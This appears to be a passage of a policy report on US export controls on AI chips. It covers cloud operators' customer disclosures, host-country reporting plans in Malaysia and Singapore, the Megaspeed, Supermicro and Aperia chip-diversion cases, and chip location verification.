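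If the Norwegian operator discloses, it can describe a possible violation and argue that there was none, citing the 2009 opinion, the wording of the 2023 rule and the House debate. It would also give BIS its lease, the tenant's name and probably its chip supplier's name, and the tenant may object that the contract is confidential. The size of any penalty is hard to predict because BIS might value the transaction by the price of 600 chips, the price of all 1,000 or the rent.

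If the operator stays silent, it risks BIS learning of the lease and pressing a doubtful legal reading. The operator could not easily claim a lack of knowledge, because it knew where its tenant was headquartered and how many chips the tenant rented. If BIS pursued the matter, a written decision not to disclose would count against the operator. BIS's May 2026 assurance that "bona fide operators" could keep using their chips may not help, because it covered only those that otherwise complied with the EAR.

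The operator could also cut the tenant to 500 chips, which is exactly half and so not "greater than 50 percent". That might solve the problem for the future, but it would not change what happened in 2024, and BIS could take it as a sign that the operator knew something was wrong. Securities law separately determines whether a listed operator must tell investors.

Timing may decide the matter, because the next time the operator orders advanced chips, its supplier will have to ask about the operator's customers and keep the answers for BIS. If the supplier reports the lease and BIS opens an inquiry before the operator discloses anything, the operator loses the credit for coming forward.

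## What cloud operators and host countries must report

A chip supplier's records are limited by what the data center operator knows about its own customers, which varies from a great deal to little more than who pays the bill.

### What an operator can see

A cloud provider that rents out its own servers has the customer's registration details and the name on the payment account. It knows how many chips the customer has reserved, and its billing system records the hours used. Its network equipment logs the internet addresses people connect from and how much data moves in and out.

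These records identify an account more reliably than they identify a user. The payment may come from a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. A login from a Beijing address suggests that someone in Beijing is using the chips, but a login from Singapore is much weaker evidence of where the user is, because engineers in China can connect through an office network or a relay service there.

Usage records show the most computing a customer could have done. For example, a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days uses 720,000 GPU-hours. At the chip's peak 16-bit rate of about 989.5 trillion operations per second, that allows at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The customer might have used them for one training run, a hundred small experiments or answering users' questions.

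The operator can sometimes guess whether a customer is training a model or serving users. A large training run tends to keep all the chips busy together for weeks, while demand from a chatbot's users rises and falls during the day. The operator can't tell from either pattern what a model is for or who will receive it. Inspecting the customer's files and code could reveal more, but customers encrypt their data, and contracts usually forbid such inspection.

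| What the operator provides | What it usually knows | What it usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Space and power for the tenant's own servers (colocation) | The tenant's name, the space rented and the electricity used | The number of chips, their users and their workloads |
| Whole physical servers (bare metal) | The customer, the exact chips, the rental period and network traffic | What software the customer runs and why |
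| Virtual machines by the hour | The account, payments, hours and login addresses | The purpose of the work |
| Any of these through a reseller | The reseller's details and total use | The reseller's clients |

Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, makes the same point about colocation in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), saying that these operators may have "limited visibility over the ultimate users". Operators can ask a reseller for its client list, but the contract may not require the reseller to answer. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators the information they now need about their customers' customers.

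### The May 2025 red flags

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began telling chip sellers to ask about cloud customers well before the Remote Access Rule. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added 11 red flags. Most concern the buyer, such as a company that had never received advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, or one that gives a home address for a large order.

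Two of the red flags concern data centers. One is a data center that does not or cannot affirm that it has enough power, cooling and space to run the chips it has ordered, since it may plan to send them elsewhere. The other is a cloud provider that does not or cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

An operator that truthfully disclosed a Chinese tenant would therefore raise the second red flag, even though such rentals appeared lawful at the time. Under the guidance, a license might be necessary if the seller knew that the chips would be used to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. To resolve the red flag, the seller had to find out what the training was for, which the operator was unlikely to know.

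BIS's May 2025 guidance gave cloud operators some notice of its later claim that a new tenant can amount to an in-country transfer, but only for weapons and military intelligence uses. BIS wrote that such a transfer could occur with chips a provider already had, if they would be used to train a model for those uses on behalf of a company headquartered in China.

BIS recommended that sellers get a written statement from the data center that it has the infrastructure to run the servers and that the end user is authorized to operate there. A cloud provider should also state that it does not give companies headquartered in the restricted countries access to the chips for training AI models. As a best practice, the seller should visit the site or use an independent auditor to verify the data center's statement. Inspecting the racks and cooling system does not reveal whose engineers are logging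 in.

The guidance calls for extra scrutiny at 10 megawatts, enough to power very roughly 7,600 H100s. The seller keeps all these statements, and BIS sees them only if it asks for them or the seller attaches them to an application.

### Remote users of licensed chips in China

For some chip sales to China, the applicant must send the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a list of remote users. Under its January 2026 policy, BIS reviews applications to send chips from the United States to customers in China and Macau case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify for this review, but Nvidia's more powerful B200 does not.

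To get this treatment, the applicant must give BIS several kinds of information about who will use the chips:

- a list of intended remote cloud users that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there;
- a description of the recipient's know-your-customer checks, which must prevent remote access by military users, parties on the Entity List and certain others;
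- if the recipient rents out computing power, confirmation that it will not pass model weights trained on the chips to users the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees;
- confirmation that the recipient will not give prohibited parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips.

The applicant may not know any of this firsthand, so BIS expects it to get the list of users from the recipient or from another party to the sale that knows them. A Chinese cloud company could name a developer that had reserved a whole cluster but could hardly name customers who would open accounts the following year. The rule sets no schedule for updating the list, though the limit on transferring model weights gives the recipient a reason to tell BIS about some new customers.

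Every shipment must also go through an independent testing laboratory that is located and headquartered in the United States and has no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. The laboratory tests a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. This test does not detect undisclosed users.

The rule allows BIS to check the applicant's statements by "any methods it deems appropriate". Inspecting a data center in China would require the Chinese government's cooperation, so BIS may have to rely mostly on documents.

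The new policy does not cover Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. If a company headquartered in Hangzhou wanted H200s for its Malaysian subsidiary, BIS would still presume that the export license should be denied. As a result, BIS requires its most specific list of remote users for data centers inside China and has no equivalent list for most of the foreign data centers where Chinese developers rent chips.

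### Data centers inside the United States

The Remote Access Rule does not cover chips in American data centers either. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have given the government more information about foreign customers of those data centers. It applied to American providers of infrastructure as a service, which rent out computing power, storage and networks.

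The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have required cloud providers to set up programs to identify their foreign customers, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Providers would also have had to report some customers' AI training. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that this duty would have applied when a provider knew of a deal with a foreign person that "results or could result" in training a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. A provider could not have avoided the duty through willful blindness.

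The words "could result" matter because a cloud company rarely sees what its customers are training. If a Beijing developer reserved 10,000 linked H100s in Virginia for two months, the provider might have had to report the deal based on the order alone. A customer renting eight chips for an afternoon would have had to identify itself, but the rental would probably not have led to a training report.

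The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA's entry, based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as not enacted, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have completed or formally withdrawn it since. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) traces the proposal to two presidential orders. The first, which President Trump issued in January 2021, in the last days of his first term, called for the identity checks. The second, from October 2023, was the source of the training reports, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

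The industry had opposed the rule. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that NetChoice, a trade group representing Amazon and Google, argued the rule would make the government even more dependent on Microsoft. Supporters answered that the rule was vital and that cloud companies needed reining in. Without the rule, American cloud companies appear to have no general duty to tell the government when a Chinese developer rents their chips at home.

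### Nvidia's 51 percent condition

Nvidia can put pressure on operators more quickly than a regulator can, because operators need its chips. In the summer of 2026, the company reportedly began demanding that at least 51 percent of an operator's business come from non-Chinese customers. The Financial Times reported the demand that November, and Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* says the FT had five sources.

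News reports differ on what Nvidia counts. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* refers to 51 percent of revenue in one place and 51 percent of services in another. An operator could pass on one measure and fail on the other. Suppose it rents 450 B200s to a Chinese developer at $4 an hour each, and 550 H100s to European customers at $2. The Chinese customer has 45 percent of the chips but provides about 62 percent of the revenue.

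Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* reports that operators must now track the Chinese share of their business, apparently by counting it themselves. TechRadar adds that they must show enough demand from customers elsewhere before Nvidia will continue the relationship. Neither article mentions an audit or explains whether a Singapore reseller with clients in Beijing counts as Chinese.

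An operator that meets Nvidia's condition can still need a license. For example, an operator with 10,000 H100s in Norway could rent 4,000 of them to a company headquartered in Shanghai and still do 60 percent of its business with non-Chinese customers. The Shanghai company would have about 63 million TPP, more than five times the threshold in section 744.24.

Nvidia's public statement that US policy encourages cloud companies "to win business everywhere they can" seems inconsistent with the reported condition. The company has also cut the number of Asian companies approved to buy its AI chips by more than half in 2026, according to TechRadar. Later in November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had paused AI server shipments to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with the Remote Access Rule. The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments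 to Thailand over US export rule*, which relays the report, says it is unclear whether the pause is temporary.

### Malaysia's permit rule and disclosure plan

Since July 14, 2025, Malaysia has required a permit from anyone who exports, transships or transits high-performance AI chips of US origin, according to Profit's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025). They must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if the chips are not already on Malaysia's list of strategic items. The existing rule applies to chips that leave or pass through the country, so a developer in Beijing who logs in to a server in Johor does not need a permit.

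On November 12, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was asked about a Malaysian company that allegedly channeled chips to Chinese users. He said that if the company had bought the chips for its own data centers, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). By November 24, he was saying that agencies were still checking the company.

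Malaysia's government plans to make data centers disclose their locations, how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. They would also have to name their operators and "hyperscale" customers, meaning the largest users of computing power. The authorities want to follow each site throughout its life, not only when they approve it. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a bill to parliament in 2027, subject to government approval.

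The duty would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. Johari told The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, that the trade ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China and would collect them over time. Tan found that understandable, because operators had never had to disclose this information and most had signed confidentiality agreements.

Operators may not have reliable import figures either. Johari acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad. The tenant is the importer in such cases, so a colocation operator might never have counted the chips. The minister did not say whether operators would have to disclose models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. Without serial numbers, inspectors could not match the servers they counted to the supplier's invoices.

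### What power use can reveal

Malaysia hopes to spot missing chips by comparing imports with electricity use. The method works best when the gap is large. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000 watts, so the same amount of power can run different amounts of hardware:

- 10,000 H100s: 10,000 × 700 watts = 7 megawatts, with 158 million TPP
- 7,000 B200s: 7,000 × 1,000 watts = 7 megawatts, with 252 million TPP

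An official who knew only the electrical power figure could misjudge computing power by more than half. The ratings also leave out the power used by other processors, memory, networking and cooling. With these included, 10,000 H100s might draw around 13 megawatts.

If a data center declared 10,000 H100s but drew only 2 megawatts for months, most of the chips would have to be idle, still in boxes or somewhere else, and officials would have good reason to visit. Even if it drew 13 megawatts, they could not be sure every chip was there, because other equipment might account for some of the load. A smuggler who removed 500 of the chips would reduce power use by only about 5 percent, which a change in workload could easily hide.

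Tom's Hardware concludes that reliable checks would require physical inventories or some way to track individual processors. Malaysia plans to charge data centers for the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they do not use it. This would make it expensive to keep an empty server hall as cover for smuggling.

Malaysia could not detect remote access from electricity use, however, because a cluster draws the same power whether its users are in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. To identify those users, it would have to rely on the customer disclosures and on operators knowing their resellers' clients.

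### Singapore, Thailand, Japan and the UAE

Singapore has not announced a similar disclosure law. Two ministries said on November 16 that they were studying the Remote Access Rule, talking to affected companies and exploring "trusted access" for Singapore businesses, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. The newspaper expects the US rule to require data centers in Singapore to audit their clients' direct and indirect owners.

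Singapore's government says it does not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws, Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Its promise of enforcement is narrower. Digital minister Josephine Teo said companies that violate Singapore's own laws could be certain of an investigation, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Lying to customs about a server's destination could violate those laws, but renting chips to a Chinese developer does not obviously do so.

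Thailand also focuses on hardware. Kirida Bhaopichitr, its vice minister for commerce, said the government would scrutinize data centers that import high-end chips and act against any that re-export them. The Thaiger, which reported the remarks, did not specify what documents the data centers would have to provide.

Japan plans to certify data centers and cloud services from fiscal 2027, mainly to protect sensitive data. AzerNEWS's *Japan plans news screening system for data centres and cloud services* says officials would examine the companies' reliability and their equipment suppliers, which would in effect exclude Chinese providers. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News adds that they would review safeguards against data leaks. None of these checks concerns who the customers are, so a Japanese-owned operator could apparently pass them all while renting its chips to a developer in Shanghai.

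In the United Arab Emirates, any reporting duties probably come from BIS's July 2026 approval and from agreements with Washington.

### Privacy, cost and sovereignty

Operators can identify a customer without reading its data, so most of these reports threaten commercial secrecy more than personal privacy. A competitor that learned how many chips a developer had rented, and for how long, could guess at the developer's plans. For Malaysia, Tan proposes a secure, confidential reporting channel that would let the authorities identify affected sites without exposing sensitive business information. That would not satisfy every tenant, because Johari has said that Malaysia would, on request, give US authorities information about sites housing particular GPUs.

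The reporting burden is hard to estimate. BIS expected its January 2026 policy to bring in 100 extra license applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That seems far too little time to collect a list of remote users from a Chinese cloud company and describe its security. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the US curbs could reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, but that figure measures lost business rather than the cost of paperwork. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* explains that it was also a worst case that assumed six months of disruption and the postponement of a quarter of ongoing construction.

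Some operators expect little trouble. The Singapore telecom company Singtel told The Business Times that its GPU rental business served only customers in Singapore, mostly public bodies and research agencies (*US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*). An operator with a few well-known local customers can answer a supplier's questions quickly, while one that sells through resellers may have to renegotiate its contracts first.

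Host countries also have reason to resent checks that Washington designed. Ramkishen Rajan, a professor at the National University of Singapore, pointed out that two companies in the same building could face different rules depending on where they are headquartered. Malaysia has still said it will comply. Its digital minister argues that a country needs strong regulation and effective enforcement to be a trusted place for AI investment. A Malaysian disclosure law would at least send the information to Malaysian officials first.

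According to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, the minister, Johari, wants to know who re-exported chips and to see the shipping manifests before acting on accusations. Some of the documents that would settle such cases are in the United States. Singapore is investigating suspected false declarations about servers. It says the American manufacturer Supermicro gave it very little information, and the Justice Department and the FBI gave it little help despite repeated requests.

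## How evasion through intermediaries came to light

Singapore wanted Supermicro's records for an investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed, the cloud company that once planned to rent data center space from Bridge. American officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China, but neither the United States nor Singapore has announced charges against the company. In two other cases that have reached court, prosecutors in New York accuse a Supermicro co-founder of helping to divert servers to China, and prosecutors in Singapore accuse a group of buyers of lying to server makers about who would use the servers.

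### Megaspeed's owners

Megaspeed began in 2015 as the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese games company, 7Road. In March 2023, five months after the first US chip controls, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company that belonged to Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident. That November, a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, bought Megaspeed. Swiftdata's owner is Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who now runs Megaspeed. Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Nvidia appointed Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days after the sale to Swiftdata.

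Singapore's company register was a poor guide to who ran Megaspeed. Alice Huang was a registered director only from March to November 2023, so a chip seller that checked the register in February 2025 would not have found her among the directors. But Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, which began its investigation that month, describes her as chief executive, chairperson and a key controller at the time of the investigation, as cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

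Nvidia told Bloomberg that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and operated entirely outside China. If that is right, Megaspeed's past connection to 7Road does not make it a covered company, since the headquarters test is based on the current parent. US investigators have been examining whether Megaspeed's listed owners are the real ones.

### Imports and missing data centers

Customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia drew public attention to the size of Megaspeed's purchases. Between 2023 and November 2025, the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 136,000 units, more than half of them Blackwell chips. The average of roughly $34,000 a unit is closer to the price of one chip than of a server. Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and did not explain how it paid for imports worth about 800 times as much.

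Bloomberg's reporters compared the customs data with company records and interviews in several countries and found that the imports did not match the data centers they could identify. They found no clear evidence that chips had gone to China. Some of the missing hardware could have been in storage or in rented halls that the reporters didn't know about. Nvidia said it had inspected Megaspeed's sites several times and accounted for all the chips.

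According to PTI's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026), The Wall Street Journal later reported that some of the servers went from Malaysia to Century Litong, a Shanghai technology company, in violation of US export controls. Chinese company records link Century Litong to an earlier venture that Alice Huang co-founded. No court has tested this account, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

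### Inspections and Nvidia's no-sell list

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) cites a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments from November 16, 2026, for this account. In September 2024, a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia hardware still in its boxes, according to a New York Times report relayed in Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. American officials worried that Megaspeed might ship the boxes elsewhere after the visit but had no conclusive evidence.

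Unopened boxes are ambiguous evidence, because any fast-growing cloud company has hardware it hasn't installed yet. A return visit a few months later could have shown whether Megaspeed had installed the hardware in the boxes.

In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. On June 24 BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports that Singapore says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed through the June visit. This seems to conflict with the New York Times account, in which American officials passed their concerns to Singapore after the 2024 inspection.

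Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the same month. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that Teter did so after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of shipments. Nvidia had therefore banned sales to Megaspeed six months before it told Bloomberg, in December 2025, that it had accounted for every chip. Nvidia could still have accounted for every chip if it counted them at other times or places, but anyone who knew only of the successful inspections would have been misled about how well the checks were working.

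The ban may not have stopped deliveries either. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. It was unclear whether they came from Nvidia or other sellers. Nvidia argues the Commerce Department had allowed it to ship.

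Jensen Huang testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024" but could not recall when he heard about the no-sell listing (Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). He had a personal relationship with Alice Huang during this period and did not report it to Nvidia's board or the government. A seller's customer checks are weaker if its chief executive has an undisclosed tie to a customer and does not know that the company's lawyers have banned sales to that customer.

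Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and blamed "our customers' customers' customer". He also said Nvidia was still investigating and had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. House members who questioned Teter a day earlier said he had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia is appointing a new chief compliance officer and setting up a board committee on export controls.

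### The blacklisting and the open investigations

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, three years after Megaspeed became an Nvidia partner. The other six include Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. BIS acted because it saw a significant risk of diversion, a much lower standard than proof of a crime.

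Company filings partly showed Apex's connection with Megaspeed. Apex lent money through Speedmatrix in 2024, and Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral, according to a Financial Times report cited in bdnews24's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of that year. The filings recorded a lender's claim on an operator's assets, which a search limited to shareholders would miss. Alibaba was also a customer, and renting it chips in Malaysia appeared lawful at the time. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

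The listing may have a gap. In HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), Chris McGuire, the former official who questioned BIS's guidance in May, points out that BIS did not apply a provision that extends Entity List restrictions to more foreign-made goods. He fears Megaspeed could still get chips made abroad unless another US rule covers them. The omission may matter less for the seven companies than he suggests, because all of them are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and the Remote Access Rule generally requires a license for advanced chips going to those countries.

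Malaysia's trade ministry says it never granted Speedmatrix the permit that exporters of AI chips have needed since July 2025 (Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*). Customs officers are now checking whether any chips left the country. If they find that Speedmatrix exported chips after the requirement began, the lack of a permit would be enough to show a violation. Earlier exports would not have needed this permit.

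Singapore police concluded in February 2026 that they had insufficient evidence against Alice Huang over suspected false declarations. The ministry blamed the limited information it had received from abroad, although Singapore had asked the United States for help with Supermicro as early as July 7, 2025, according to Berita Harian's *MHA*. The police gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in Megaspeed, returned her passport and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom have been in Singapore since the investigation began.

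Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and review its compliance. A full inventory with serial numbers would do much to settle whether the chips are missing.

### The Supermicro prosecution

Prosecutors in New York have stronger evidence about a different route. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), along with Ruei-Tsang Chang of its Taiwan office and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. Scannell (2026) reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* that the charges are conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to defraud the United States. The indictment does not name Supermicro, which says that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it is cooperating.

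Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, ordered servers in its own name and passed them on to buyers in China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure is for purchases, though many headlines treat the whole sum as diverted. iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China* also gives the government's narrower figure, about $510 million worth of servers sent to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

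Supermicro's sales records contained a clue. Company-1 was its 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in revenue, and its orders then grew enormously. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, describes what the indictment says about the checks that followed:

- In late 2024, Supermicro's compliance team began an audit of the customer. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor to carry it out.
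- In August 2025, Supermicro planned a stricter audit. Sun and Chang allegedly filled warehouses with non-working replicas, and the employee who was supposed to inspect them was elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense. Sun reported that the audit had covered 2,107 units.
- In December 2025, BIS sent its own inspector. The defendants allegedly used replicas again, and Sun posed as someone from Company-1's law firm.

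The public case rests on surveillance footage and the defendants' messages, though an inspector who asked to see the servers running would probably have exposed the replicas. In January 2025 Liaw allegedly wrote, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on that date, and honest sellers also hurried to ship before it, so the message proves little by itself. Other messages are more damaging. In August 2025 a broker allegedly sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about chip-smuggling arrests, and Liaw kept working with Chang and Sun.

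News reports do not identify what first led the FBI to investigate. The charges came about two years after the orders began and three months after the BIS inspection.

A court filing showed on October 9, 2026, that Sun had pleaded guilty to four counts (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was at large when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea settles only his own guilt, although the government could call him as a witness against the others.

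The link to Alibaba is much less certain. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Company-1 is a Bangkok-based business that played a key part in Thailand's national AI program, and that Alibaba was one of several final customers. The indictment charges neither company. Alibaba's statement about Apex, Megaspeed's lender, does not address the Thai allegation.

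In a similar case in 2006, Supermicro pleaded guilty to exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai, and set up an internal export-control program. It paid three agencies a total of about $455,000. The Treasury Department noted that Supermicro had not voluntarily disclosed the violation.

### Singapore's case over server declarations

Singapore's law minister said in March 2025 that an anonymous tip had started a fraud case over servers sent from Singapore to Malaysia, and that no foreign government had asked for an investigation. Police had just charged three men. The minister said the servers might contain Nvidia chips, but he didn't know whether Malaysia was their final destination (Gao and Hawkins, 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*).

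The case depends on what the buyers told the manufacturers. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of Aperia, a Singapore group, told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. Another defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Supermicro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them out (The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*). A supplier told this today would have to ask who would be renting the servers.

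Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that in November 2026 police charged two companies and Shi Bingjie, who held senior posts at both, with acquiring the proceeds of crime. The companies were allegedly the next step in the chain, buying 917 servers from Aperia International for more than $100 million in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. If the allegation is true, Aperia's own invoices would have contradicted its statement that it was the end user. Dell, Supermicro and Asus would not normally see those invoices.

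Prosecutors have now charged five people and six companies. Alan Wei, Aperia's former chief executive, and three Aperia companies are contesting all the charges, their lawyers told The Straits Times. Shi's lawyer says his client is cooperating, and Li's lawyers declined to comment to The Wall Street Journal. Shi and the two companies are due back in court on January 4, 2027.

Singapore is prosecuting the defendants for fraud under its own law rather than for breaches of US export controls, so a conviction would establish that they lied to their suppliers but not that any chips reached China. This makes the case easier to prove, since prosecutors can rely on the buyers' emails and don't have to find the servers.

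The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Li was also deeply involved in running Megaspeed. The charges against him do not mention the company.

### Which records worked

The table measures the time from the earliest known dealings to the first charges or blacklisting. Investigators may have acted privately much sooner.

| Case | What first drew official attention | Evidence known so far | Time to public action |
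|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Suspicious activity that the Commerce Department noticed while monitoring for diversion | Customs data, company registers, Nvidia's sales records | 3 years (November 2023 to November 2026) |
| Supermicro | Not public | Defendants' messages, camera footage | About 2 years (2024 to March 2026) |
| Singapore servers | An anonymous tip | Buyers' statements to server makers | 15 months (November 2023 to February 2025) |

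Customs data were the best public evidence of scale in the Megaspeed case, and reporters could use them without Nvidia's or Megaspeed's cooperation. Because the data record only border crossings, they can show that a company imported far more than it appears to need, but not where the surplus went.

Invoices alone can lead investigators to look for chips in the wrong country. In early 2025, buyers in Singapore accounted for more than a fifth of Nvidia's billing, but chips delivered there accounted for less than 1 percent of its revenue. Investigators therefore also need delivery addresses and the records of server makers and distributors, which is presumably why they asked Nvidia about indirect sales. Supplier records also preserve false statements, which makes them very useful in the Singapore case.

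Site inspections have the worst record of the four. Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed reportedly found everything in order, BIS's visit found boxes, and inspectors checking Company-1 allegedly counted replicas. The refused inspections were arguably more informative, since they led Nvidia to stop selling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice so that companies cannot prepare. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the Supermicro allegations support this.

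Informants may have inside knowledge of the resale or the false paperwork. The Singapore tip led to charges fastest, but one case is weak evidence that tips work better in general. The US Senate has passed a bill to encourage tips, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, and sent it to the House. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bill would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected when their original information leads to a penalty, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. An informant could receive between $25 million and $76 million from a fine as large as Applied Materials' $252 million.

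### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let a supplier check on a chip without visiting it. In the version that relies on signals, or pings, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

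distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometers away, so it could be in Johor but not in China. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a reply after 50 milliseconds would not prove that the chip had left Malaysia. Using several servers in different places could narrow down its position.

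A quick, correctly signed reply proves that the chip with that key was within range at that moment, provided nobody has extracted the key. Chips that are switched off or still in their boxes cannot reply, so a missing reply is not evidence of smuggling. But if thousands of chips failed to reply for months after delivery, investigators would know which serial numbers to ask about. Plastic replicas like those that allegedly passed for servers in the Supermicro case could not reply either.

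The check does not identify who is using the chip. If an engineer in Beijing rents a server in Johor, the chip stays in Johor and responds correctly to every ping.

### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges. The committee's text would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can, as far as practicable, reliably verify whether someone has diverted them.

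Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections and company attestations as alternatives to pings for that mechanism. The Commerce Department would choose among them, according to Rehman. If it chose periodic inspections or company attestations, it would rely on the kinds of checks that allegedly failed in the Supermicro and Singapore cases. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, has said that every chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing which country it goes to, but the committee's version does not guarantee this.

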